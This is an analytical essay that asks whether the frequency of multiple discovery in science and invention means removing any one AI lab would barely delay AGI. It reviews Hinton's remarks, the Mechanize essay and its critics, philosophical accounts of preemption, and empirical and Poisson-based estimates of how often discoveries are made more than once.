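# Simultaneous invention as evidence that AI progress is overdetermined

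## The argument from simultaneous invention

Simultaneous invention, or multiple discovery, happens when two or more people arrive at the same result without knowing of each other's work. Historians have collected cases of it for more than a century. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same idea when they ask how much their own part mattered. Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist who began working in 1972 on the methods behind systems such as ChatGPT. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*).

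Hinton's subject was neural networks, mathematical models loosely inspired by the brain in which many simple units pass signals along connections of adjustable strength. Programmers write a procedure for learning rather than the network's rules. During training, that procedure runs through many examples and adjusts the connections until the network's answers improve. The finished network's structure comes from the data, as Hinton explained in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024. Deep learning uses many layers of units. It takes a great deal of calculation, or compute, most of which runs on graphics processors, chips first designed for drawing images that do thousands of small sums at once. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT)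 and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Many of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

Hinton has since made his excuse more specific. In an interview published in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he guessed that without him things "might have been delayed a week or two", because plenty of others were working on similar ideas. He thought Newton and Einstein were different, because without them the wait would have been long.

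A week or two is hard to reconcile with Hinton's other recollections. He told Zhao that perhaps a hundred people worldwide were working on these ideas when he and his colleagues were, 20 or 40 years ago. In the Nobel Prize interview he recalled that almost everybody in computer science thought neural networks were nonsense, and that AI journals more or less refused to print work on them. He also said that he and Terry Sejnowski would not have come up with the theory of the Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network that helped win him the prize, without talking to each other. Somebody else might still have got there, but few other people were working in such a small and unpopular field. Hinton also made both versions of the excuse while discussing whether he regretted his work, so his remarks are better taken as a statement of the argument than as evidence for it.

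Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Important advances are usually multiples: two or more people or groups made them independently, each without knowing the other's result or that the other had succeeded.
2. A multiple did not need its discoverer. Take away whoever came first, and a runner-up supplies the same thing soon afterwards.
3. The advances behind modern deep learning are multiples.
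4. So removing any one laboratory would have delayed AGI little or not at all.

A good enough count would, in principle, settle whether advances are usually multiples. The claim that a multiple did not need its discoverer depends heavily on what "soon" means. How much the first inventor mattered depends on the gap before the second, which might be a few hours or fifteen years. The argument also jumps from premises about ideas to a conclusion about organisations, even though laboratories also raise money, buy graphics processors, and decide what to publish and what to sell.

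### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, give the fullest recent statement of the case. The three founded Mechanize, a startup whose business is automating work with AI, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help accelerate the inevitable. They therefore have a commercial interest in convincing readers that full automation will arrive no matter who builds it.

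They describe technology as a tree of dependencies that nobody designed. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could invent the telescope, and to generate electricity before they could invent electric light. Once the prerequisites exist, they argue, invention follows quickly, and humanity ends up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever anyone chooses.

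Their historical cases are good. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through it. Smelters still use the process. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April; von Ohain's design was the first to fly, in 1939. The closest case is the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for it on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a formal notice of an invention still in progress, for an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's papers fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth.

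Barnett and colleagues support these with the sociologist Robert Merton's view that multiples are the normal pattern in science, and that singletons, discoveries with only one known maker, are the exceptions that need explaining. They give much weaker evidence for extending the argument to deep learning, an estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. That short gap suggests that compute was what had been missing, but it doesn't show that a second laboratory was ready to build a similar model.

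Their other evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two civilisations had been separated for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigated and terraced farmland, street grids around central plazas, a concept of zero, currency, and a monarch with officials to collect taxes. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and their relatives, which evolved separately but have much the same camera-like structure.

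They also address the obvious counterexamples. Countries have held back nuclear power, they argue, because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price, whereas many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no such substitute. Human cloning looks like a real case of restraint, but its competitive benefits would take many decades to show, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Bans and barriers, in their view, "only delay the inevitable". Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but some machinery still got out, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years.

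### Whether, when and in what form

The word "inevitable" conflates three questions: whether anyone will invent a thing, when they will, and what form it will take. An outcome can be inevitable in one of these respects and contingent (dependent on particular people, groups or accidents) in another.

The Aztec comparison is almost entirely evidence about whether a technology will be invented, rather than when. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica thousands of years apart, which is decent evidence that settled states tend to develop writing but is useless for dating anything to the nearest decade. The telephone and the jet engine do provide evidence about timing, because we know how far apart their independent inventions were. Timing is what matters when assessing a single laboratory's effect. It would be strange to think that AGI could never exist without one particular company,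 so the disagreement is over a difference of months or years in when it arrives. Barnett and colleagues allow for delay but don't estimate its length.

How an outcome comes about can matter even to someone who thinks it is inevitable. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, illustrates this with the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to run its colonies forever, so America, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent eventually. America broke away quickly, Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The author similarly worries that developing AI faster leaves a society less time to adapt and prepare, even if AI was always going to be developed.

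In *Technocalvinism*, Drago challenges the premise that a multiple did not need its discoverer, or at least the large conclusions that Barnett and colleagues draw from it. (He too has a stake, as co-founder of a startup, Workshop Labs, and as an advocate of AI that assists workers instead of replacing them.) He accepts that multiples are common, because when technology A makes B possible, many clever people notice and several of them build it. But he denies that this fixes the order or the form of what people build. Nothing in nature requires tools for cyberattack to come before tools for cyberdefence. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but never on carts. Roman builders made a concrete that nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years.

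The wheel is the more instructive of these because people discovered it but did not take it up. Movable type had a similar history. Printers in China had it centuries before Gutenberg, but casting type for thousands of characters was laborious, and the technique spread in Europe, where an alphabet needs only a few dozen. So the date of a discovery can be a poor guide to when anything changes. The ancient cases also do not apply well to AI laboratories, which read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so a useful method is unlikely to vanish from the field for two millennia.

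Drago's case is stronger for recent choices within AI. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, although publishing was not the most profitable use of it. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, funded by wealthy donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, which most of its own staff did not expect to succeed, and the investment boom followed. These were choices by organisations rather than discoveries, so a count of co-discoverers has no bearing on them, and they directly challenge the argument's step from ideas to organisations. Drago thinks that such choices brought AGI decades closer. He cites expert forecasts of the time remaining, which have shrunk tenfold since 2020. That change shows that the experts were surprised, but not how much of the surprise came from these choices, or how soon another company would have made similar ones.

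He also complains that the thesis is unfalsifiable, because if a technology never arrives, the thesis's defenders can always reply that it was not decisive or that it will arrive later. That is a fair complaint about the claim that somebody will invent a technology eventually, but not about the claim that the runner-up was less than a year behind, which anyone can check using dated papers and working systems.

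Another objection is that a handful of people and moments may have most of the influence over events. If so, the premise that multiples did not need their discoverers could hold for the typical invention but fail for the few that matter most. One example of such influence is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and declined to report it as an attack. Petrov is an awkward precedent for invention, because he had to decide on the spot and nobody was racing to decide first, whereas a rival inventor may have years to catch up. He is a better precedent for the choices on Drago's list.

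### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have studied the claim that "somebody else would have" for half a century, mostly through examples about assassins and broken bottles. They start from a test that David Lewis proposed in 1973, under which one event depends on another if it would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out this test, which runs into trouble when a back-up cause would have produced the same event anyway.

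Suppose two assassins shoot a dictator at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed him. This is overdetermination in the strict sense, because two sufficient causes both act and neither interferes with the other. Now suppose both take aim, but the second sees the first pull her trigger and holds his fire. This is preemption, in which one cause stops another that would otherwise have acted. The dictator's death does not depend on the first assassin, since the second would have shot him, yet she clearly killed him. Lewis addressed this by tracing a chain of dependence. By the time her bullet is in the air, the second assassin has stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on her firing it.

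The same distinction applies to Hinton's excuse that "somebody else would have" done it. If that is true, the outcome didn't depend on him, but he could still have caused it.

In another standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Collins points out in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* that without Suzy the bottle would still have shattered, but a moment later and in a slightly different way. Cases like this pushed Lewis towards a later theory, in which causation is a matter of whether, when and how one event happens depending on whether, when and how another does. The word "inevitable" blurs these same three questions. Jonathan Bennett's example of a forest fire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, shows how different their answers can be. Rain in December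 delays a fire from January to February. Most people would refuse to call the rain a cause of the fire, but would call it the cause of the delay. Similarly, a laboratory could be no part of the reason that AGI happens at all, but a large part of the reason that it happens early.

Invention is nearly always a case of preemption. Strict overdetermination would require two inventions, each sufficient on its own, to come into use together without either displacing the other. Hall and Héroult come fairly close. Far more often, news of the first result spreads, and rivals either drop their own attempts or finish them too late to affect the outcome. In looser and more common usage, an outcome is overdetermined if removing any one of its actual causes would not have prevented it. Preemption meets this weaker definition, and AI progress might be overdetermined in this sense.

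A rival who finishes late has a paper or patent filing that lets a historian count the invention as a multiple, but one who gives up on hearing the news may leave only notes, and the historian counts a singleton. Lists of multiples therefore miss some runners-up, though that doesn't mean every singleton had one. Philosophers can stipulate that the second assassin in their story would have fired and hit the target. When a real laboratory abandoned a project halfway, someone has to work out whether it would have succeeded and how long it would have taken.

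## How often important ideas are found more than once

The argument's first premise is that important advances are usually made independently by more than one person or group. Some researchers have tested this by collecting famous inventions and looking for rival inventors. Others take a whole body of ordinary work, such as the protein structures in a database or the patents granted over some years, and count how often two groups produced the same thing. More than half of famous inventions had some kind of rival effort, compared with about 3% of ordinary scientific results and roughly one patent application in 5,000. Whether the premise holds for an advance in AI therefore depends a good deal on whether that advance is more like the famous inventions or the ordinary work.

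### Lists of famous cases

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known early list, which contains 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, drew on 264 cases from 1600 to 1950. According to Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later collected 1,434 cases over a decade of manual searching.

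Different people have independently observed that discoveries tend to be made more than once. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, named some of these people, including Macaulay, Engels, Bukharin and Einstein, and complained that they kept rediscovering the same fact without taking it any further. Kolata (2006), in *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered*, quotes the statistician Stephen Stigler making much the same remark.

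These long lists prove only that multiples happen. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that their compilers never tried to survey all ideas, so we can't calculate what share were found more than once. Merton's 264 multiples would be 88% of the important discoveries made between 1600 and 1950 if there were 300 in total, but less than 1% if there were 30,000. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley made the bolder claim that nearly all of the canonical inventions had near-simultaneous rivals, but he too worked from famous cases.

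Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, started with a list of inventions instead of a list of multiples, so he could calculate what share of inventions were multiples. He took the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each for other inventors. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of the inventions (55%). For 72 (38%), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did.

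The difference between those two numbers matters a lot for the argument. To reach 105, Potter also counted people who had only described a workable mechanism, and people who had made a serious attempt on roughly the right lines but failed. Wilhelm Ostwald counts as a rival to Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch because he too tried to make ammonia using high pressure and a metal catalyst, but failed. Julius Lilienfeld counts for the transistor because he filed a patent on a similar device in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own. Potter thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time, so his patent is good evidence that somebody else would have had the idea, but much weaker evidence that anybody else would have built a transistor by 1948.

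The 72 are therefore the better guide to whether a runner-up was available, and they include some impressive cases. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. A team in Berlin invented the electron microscope in 1931, and Reinhold Rüdenberg invented it independently in 1932. But Potter set no limit on the time between rivals, and some of the gaps are long. Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph powered by Volta's battery in 1804, and Samuel Morse, who seems not to have known of the earlier attempts, started on his in 1832. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first operated his in America. Those attempts could mean that the reaper was bound to come or that it was very hard to get right.

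Potter had expected the rate to vary more than it did. It changed little between 1800 and 1970 and was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. The share with several successes may have fallen in the twentieth century. His categories are small, so chance could hide a real difference. He also relied on what historians had recorded, which could bias the count in either direction. A priority dispute like the one over the telephone leaves detailed records of both inventors, but someone who gave up in 1840 probably left none.

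### Samples of ordinary work

The studies of ordinary work start with papers or patents that nobody chose for their fame. Clancy reviews five of them.

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever scooped them. About 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 16% said more than once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that the typical project was half finished, and so doubles this to about 2.5% per project. The two results fit together reasonably well, since at that rate a scientist would need about 40 projects to have a 63% chance of being scooped at least once. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because scientists who had dropped a project after a rival finished first would no longer have called it their current research.

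Hill and Stein had much better records. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and normally deposit their models in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps them confidential until publication. So when two teams finish at about the same time, the database holds dated evidence of both, including the team that lost. Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one team working on them. Their count covers nearly the whole field, but it leaves out any team that was a year from finishing when a competitor published, and it treats work on closely related proteins as the same discovery.

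Painter and colleagues built a dictionary of the technical words used in articles on evolutionary medicine from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones from 2007 to 2011. A new word usually meant that somebody had borrowed an idea from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that lasted beyond their first year, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in that first year. Clancy thinks the real figure is nearer 2% or 3%, because one author can publish two papers containing the same new word. The calendar-year cut-off is also arbitrary, since two papers a month apart do not count if one came out in December and the other in January.

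Scientists who credit two papers with the same finding tend to cite both inside the same brackets. Bikard searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for pairs repeatedly cited this way and found 10,927. The paired papers were very similar in wording and date, and journals had often printed them back to back. Dividing the number of pairs by PubMed's 29.3 million papers gives less than 0.04%, but most of those papers may not have been eligible. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and at least three of the papers citing both had to be available in full. The rate would be nearly 4% if only one PubMed paper in a hundred met those conditions, and about 0.4% if one in ten did. Bikard's collection is therefore more useful for studying simultaneous discoveries than for estimating how common they are.

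Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, the United States awarded patents to the first inventor rather than the first applicant. When two groups applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years, which gives a rate of 0.02%, even if every interference was a true case of simultaneous invention. But an interference could begin only if both inventors applied and an examiner noticed the overlap. For example, the count excludes inventors who found a rival's patent and decided not to apply.

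All five studies measure only how often a second group finishes, or nearly finishes, the same work before news of the first group's result stops it. A low rate is compatible with the second group being five years behind. Clancy converts the rates into rough odds that someone else would have made a discovery later if the first group had missed it, but that takes further assumptions about how the chance changes over time.

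### Why the counts differ

The 38% and 3% figures are compatible because they describe different populations. Clancy argues that multiples are relatively common among ideas that people can see will be big, and rare among the rest. When a problem is visibly important, many people work on it, and two of them are likely to succeed at about the same time. If only one laboratory in the world is interested in a particular protein, another is unlikely to solve its structure that year.

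Potter's cases fit this well. Steel rusted, miners' lamps set off explosions, and gunpowder filled battlefields with smoke. Everyone concerned knew about these problems and that a solution would be valuable. The inventors also drew on the same materials and techniques, so it is not surprising that several arrived at similar answers.

Merton's theory included this condition from the start. He thought that discoveries become virtually inevitable when both the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues, who cite him to support their view that AI's future is already settled, keep the first condition but mostly leave out the second, which is a serious omission. Merton warned that historians ordinarily know only about the scientists who succeeded, not how many others worked on the same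 problem and failed, so they can't tell how many people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He also wrote that if governments trying to avoid "wasteful duplication" in research funded only one or two grants for a problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

For much of the history of neural networks, few people worked on them, perhaps a hundred worldwide by Hinton's recollection. Today hundreds of well-funded teams work on language models, so it would be a mistake to use one rate of multiple discovery for both periods.

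Clancy thinks ideas are less likely to be found more than once if their importance becomes clear only later. Few people are looking for them, so if the person who would have found one first misses it, nobody else may find it. Potter partly disagrees. His list includes inventions that looked important at the time, such as the miners' safety lamp, and others that came to look important only later, such as electrical induction, the production of a current by a changing magnetic field. A high proportion of the list as a whole was invented independently more than once, so he doubts that many ideas get missed because their importance isn't yet clear. He concedes that this is weak evidence, since he did not sort the inventions into the two groups and compare them.

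Potter's reply has a further problem. A list of historic inventions includes only those that somebody made and other people took up. Wikipedia's timeline therefore omits any idea that would have been valuable but that its one potential discoverer never pursued. Potter's 190 inventions can show how often a successful invention had a rival, but not how many inventions never happened because they lacked a first inventor, which was the risk that worried Clancy.

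### Whether the discoveries were the same, and independent

*Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) describes the phenomenon as two or more people independently giving expression to a "similar" theory, form, model or invention. How often this happens depends largely on how similar the ideas must be. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that the classic lists group together inventions that share little more than a general type. The steam turbine, for example, is listed as a multiple because Gustaf de Laval invented one in 1882 and Charles Parsons another in 1884. But they were different types of machine. De Laval wanted something small and extremely fast to drive a cream separator, while Parsons wanted to generate electricity. The historian Edward Constant studied steam turbines and water wheels in 1978 because of this problem, and stressed how much the supposed multiples differed.

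Don Patinkin, another economist, proposed a stricter test in 1983. A scientist should get credit for a discovery only if it was part of the central message of their work, and not a remark that looks prophetic in hindsight. He was thinking of claims that other economists had anticipated Keynes's theory of employment. Many of the early descriptions in Potter's wider count would probably also fail this test.

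Two inventions don't need to be identical, though, for the second to have limited the delay if the first inventor had dropped out. People would have used whatever the runner-up had, and it only had to do the same job. A different design can do that well, but a nearly identical idea can be useless if its author never saw what it was for.

Li and colleagues tried to measure this sort of substitution on a very large scale, using more than 40 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2020. They started from a measure called the disruption index, which they calculate as

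D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later authors cite the new paper and have stopped citing what came before it. Li and colleagues argue that such a paper has replaced its own most-cited reference, in the way that light bulbs replaced candles. If two papers both replace the same reference, they count as versions of one discovery. They applied this to 12,564 highly cited and disruptive papers and concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples.

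Some of their examples are convincing. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both built on Kurt Gödel's work of 1931, and in 1936 they independently gave equivalent accounts of what it means to compute something. The method as a whole is much looser. To check that a paper and the reference it replaces concern the same problem, Li and colleagues compared their subject labels, which matched 62% of the time against 1.5% by chance. But there are only 292 labels, and one of them is "Molecular Biology". Two papers can share that label, and even a favourite reference, without having discovered the same thing. Li and colleagues also count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having reached the double helix in 1953 independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model, so the two groups were not working in ignorance of each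 other.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the disruption index also goes wrong when one co-discoverer cites another. In 1964 Peter Higgs, and separately François Englert and Robert Brout, explained how certain particles can have mass. Higgs cited the other paper, so later papers that cited both were citing Higgs and one of his references, and they counted toward *b* instead of *a*. That one reference lowered his paper's score from 0.28, in the top 2% of papers, to −0.27, in the bottom 1%. A search that keeps only high scores could therefore miss some of the clearest multiples in physics.

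Kim and colleagues instead trained a model to place each physics paper in an abstract space according to the later work that drew on it, so that papers physicists use in the same way end up close together. They then found 18,417 pairs of nearest neighbours published in the same year, and checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, 30 belonged to authors who had split one result across several papers, and 16 were neither. So even among the most promising candidates, fewer than half were multiples in the sense the argument requires. This doesn't give a rate for physics as a whole, because Kim and colleagues checked only papers that the model had already paired.

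Independence is hard to establish from old records too. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Potter left out such cases when he could identify them. Otherwise he generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent, and he included inventors who had merely heard that others were trying.

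The number of independent discoveries of an idea can depend heavily on how strictly one defines independence. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) traces the mathematics of systems on the verge of abrupt change through fields as different as power grids, neuroscience and traffic flow. Depending on the definition, researchers in between six and twelve of the fields discovered it independently. The biologist Stuart Kauffman is a borderline case because he had spent time around the Santa Fe Institute, where such ideas were circulating. The neuroscientists John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz are another, since they cited a physicist who had got there first.

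### Singletons as forestalled multiples

Merton's argument went beyond the cases he listed to the hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. On this view, a singleton is usually a discovery that others would also have made if news of the first had not stopped them.

Important ideas are certainly found more than once, but it is difficult to know how often. One of Merton's arguments was that scientists behave as though they had rivals, caring intensely about priority and hurrying into print. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. Still, Hagstrom's survey suggests how scientists could be right to worry even if most of their projects had no close competitor. A scientist who will probably be beaten to at least one result in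 a career has good reason to hurry on every project, because they can't know in advance which one it will be.

The phrase "in principle" also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if no rival turns up in the records, one can always suppose that a rival would have appeared later. A test requires cases in which someone made a discovery but the news did not get out. Merton found a good example in Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other scientists went on to make them again, which is direct evidence that those discoveries did not depend on him. But Cavendish worked on central problems of physics and chemistry, where one would most expect multiples.

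Protein structures offer another test. Because deposits in the Protein Data Bank usually stay confidential for a time, a rival team can finish its work without knowing that another team finished first. If most singletons were interrupted multiples, with a runner-up close behind, many proteins should have a second team that finished this way. Hill and Stein found such teams for about one protein in 34. Many more teams may have been at an earlier stage, but they were not close to finishing.

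Lück and colleagues used a change in American patent law to study the effect of news directly. Since 2000 the patent office has published most applications 18 months after filing, whereas it used to keep them secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. They compared applicants from just before and just after the change. Earlier publication led to 5% to 15% fewer later applications that overlapped with a pending one. So news does prevent some duplicate inventions, as Merton supposed, but most of the overlap continued even when inventors could have looked up the earlier application. Perhaps they did not search very hard, or they knew about it and were trying to claim something slightly different.

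Clancy also roughly estimated that up to 8% of patented inventions are reinvented in a later decade. He based this on how often applicants abandoned an application after an examiner cited an existing patent as grounds for blocking it. He is unsure how to interpret the figure, because it includes people who had read the earlier patent and tried to adapt it, and excludes people who read it and decided not to bother.

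Merton thought that others would eventually have rediscovered everything a genius found, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them, each supplying a part. He considered one such scientist "the functional equivalent" of a group of less gifted ones. If he is right, a scientist can be very hard to replace even when every one of their discoveries is a multiple. Without that scientist, many discoveries would be delayed at once, each until a different person made it, and later discoveries that needed several of them would have to wait for the last.

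### Research communities cut off from each other

News of a discovery can stop rivals from making it themselves only if it reaches them. If two scientific communities lose contact for years, Merton's hypothesis implies that each should make the other's discoveries. Wars and closed borders have occasionally created roughly these conditions.

The First World War split European and American science into two camps. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy describes, found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and that the share of citations going to the other side's recent work fell by 85%. To see how this affected research, they translated paper titles into English, reduced the words to their roots, and used a statistical method to identify titles on similar topics. Then they compared each paper with the five most similar papers from its own side and the five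 most similar from the enemy's.

Before 1914, an American paper's title was about as close to its nearest counterparts in Germany and the other Central Powers as to those in America. The distance between the two sides then grew every year until the war ended. It stopped growing once journals circulated again, but it did not disappear, and scientists from the two sides still seldom met. This looks more like two communities pursuing different research than two communities making the same discoveries in parallel. However, titles are a crude guide because they show what people were working on, and two groups can approach the same result from different topics. Each side also had its own wartime shortages and military needs, so the loss of journals may not explain all of the divergence.

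Borjas and Doran documented how far American and Soviet mathematics grew apart during the Cold War, in a study of what happened to American mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed. Andrei Kolmogorov had been developing major results in probability since the 1930s, and over four decades he drew many of the best young Soviet mathematicians to Moscow. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, joined him as a teenager in the 1950s, solved one of David Hilbert's famous problems, and helped found a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague. He had already asked everyone in America who might have known the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done much more work on problems of that kind.

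Some of the best evidence for contingency comes from American mathematics, where whole areas stayed underdeveloped for decades because one exceptional teacher happened to be in Moscow. America had the same prerequisites and plenty of able mathematicians.

Isolated communities sometimes converge on very specific results. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently founded the theory of NP-completeness, which concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Cook published in 1971 and Levin in 1973. In an older and more remarkable case, Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the sequence of fractions now called the Bernoulli numbers. Their books appeared posthumously, in 1712 and 1713. This match is hard to attribute to a general trend in the science of the day, since the two men belonged to almost entirely separate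 traditions.

The size of the community may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola asked groups of people to invent categories for things they had never seen. Large groups that had no contact with each other arrived at very similar categories. This is what one would expect if convergence depends on the number of people searching, although sorting unfamiliar objects is very different from proving theorems.

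Clancy points out that the Soviet case does not fit the low rates from ordinary papers well either. If only 2% or 3% of ideas had a second discoverer, and the separation had been complete, most of what Soviet mathematicians knew in 1990 should have been new to Americans. Americans did find a lot that was new, and cited Soviet work much more often afterwards. Yet the total number of mathematics papers hardly changed, and neither did the number of citations they received. The separation may never have been complete. Another possibility is that American mathematicians had been making good progress on other problems, and that a field can miss many particular discoveries without falling far behind overall.

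## From two discoverers to a length of delay

Scientists would sometimes make the same discovery even if chance alone decided who found what. Imagine a thousand possible discoveries and a thousand successes, each as likely to fall on one discovery as on another. The successes will not spread themselves out evenly. Some discoveries will end up with two or three discoverers and others with none. If m is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, the share with exactly k discoverers is about

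P(k) = mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. This is the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events. When m is 1, nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, exactly one person makes another 37%, and two or more people make the remaining 26%.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested this model for multiples in 1963. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, Simonton describes testing it in 1978 on the cases collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The model predicted almost all of the variation in how many discoverers the multiples had. Simonton concluded that progress was "to a large measure indeterminate", because a process random enough to give many discoveries two discoverers also leaves a large proportion with none. Earlier writers had taken long lists of multiples as proof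 that progress was inevitable. He thought luck played too big a part for the theory of great geniuses to be a better explanation. In a second study, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he compared chance, genius and the spirit of the age as explanations. Chance was the best explanation and the spirit of the age the second best.

The multiples let us estimate how many possible discoveries nobody made. In a Poisson distribution with mean m, the ratio of discoveries with three discoverers to those with two is m/3. Merton's list has 51 of the former and 179 of the latter, so m is about 0.85, and people would have missed about 43% of the possible discoveries. Potter's list of historic inventions gives a similar estimate. If 38% of the inventions made had more than one successful inventor, m is about 0.89 and the share missed is 41%.

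The fit is less good for discoveries with many discoverers. This table compares Merton's 264 multiples with a Poisson distribution whose average is 1.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Poisson model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

The last row is a small part of the list, so the model can account for nearly all of the variation and still get that row badly wrong. Li and colleagues found the same excess of discoveries with many discoverers in four collections, including Merton's, Simonton's and a set of 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank. They therefore reject the Poisson model, but still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable because discoveries arise from historical context rather than from isolated geniuses.

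The excess doesn't support that conclusion. Its most likely explanation is that some discoveries attract far more searchers than others. Suppose a fifth of possible discoveries average three discoverers each and the rest average half a discoverer. The overall average is still 1, and discoveries with six or more discoverers become nearly 30 times as common. But the share that nobody makes rises from 37% to 50%, because most of the effort goes to a few popular problems. Models that match the observed multiples equally well can give very different estimates of how many discoveries people missed, so Simonton's conclusion is more secure than any particular percentage.

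### Adding dates

The Poisson model doesn't include dates, which makes "missed" hard to interpret. If 2.9% of solved proteins had more than one team, m is only about 0.06, and the model implies that biologists missed 94% of the structures they could have solved. They would probably have solved most of those eventually, but estimating how long that would have taken requires a rate.

Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two’s?*, sets out a simple version with rates, which he credits to his fellow computer scientist Ken Regan. Mathematicians work on a problem without contact, and each has a constant chance per year of solving it. Once someone does, it takes a time u for the news to reach the others. If the others' combined discovery rate is R, the chance that at least one of them also finds a proof before hearing is

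1 − e⁻ᴿᵘ

If the others would produce one proof every 20 years on average, and news takes three months to spread, this comes to about 1.2%, or one theorem in 80. Faster communication makes multiples rarer, even if the runner-up is just as close behind.

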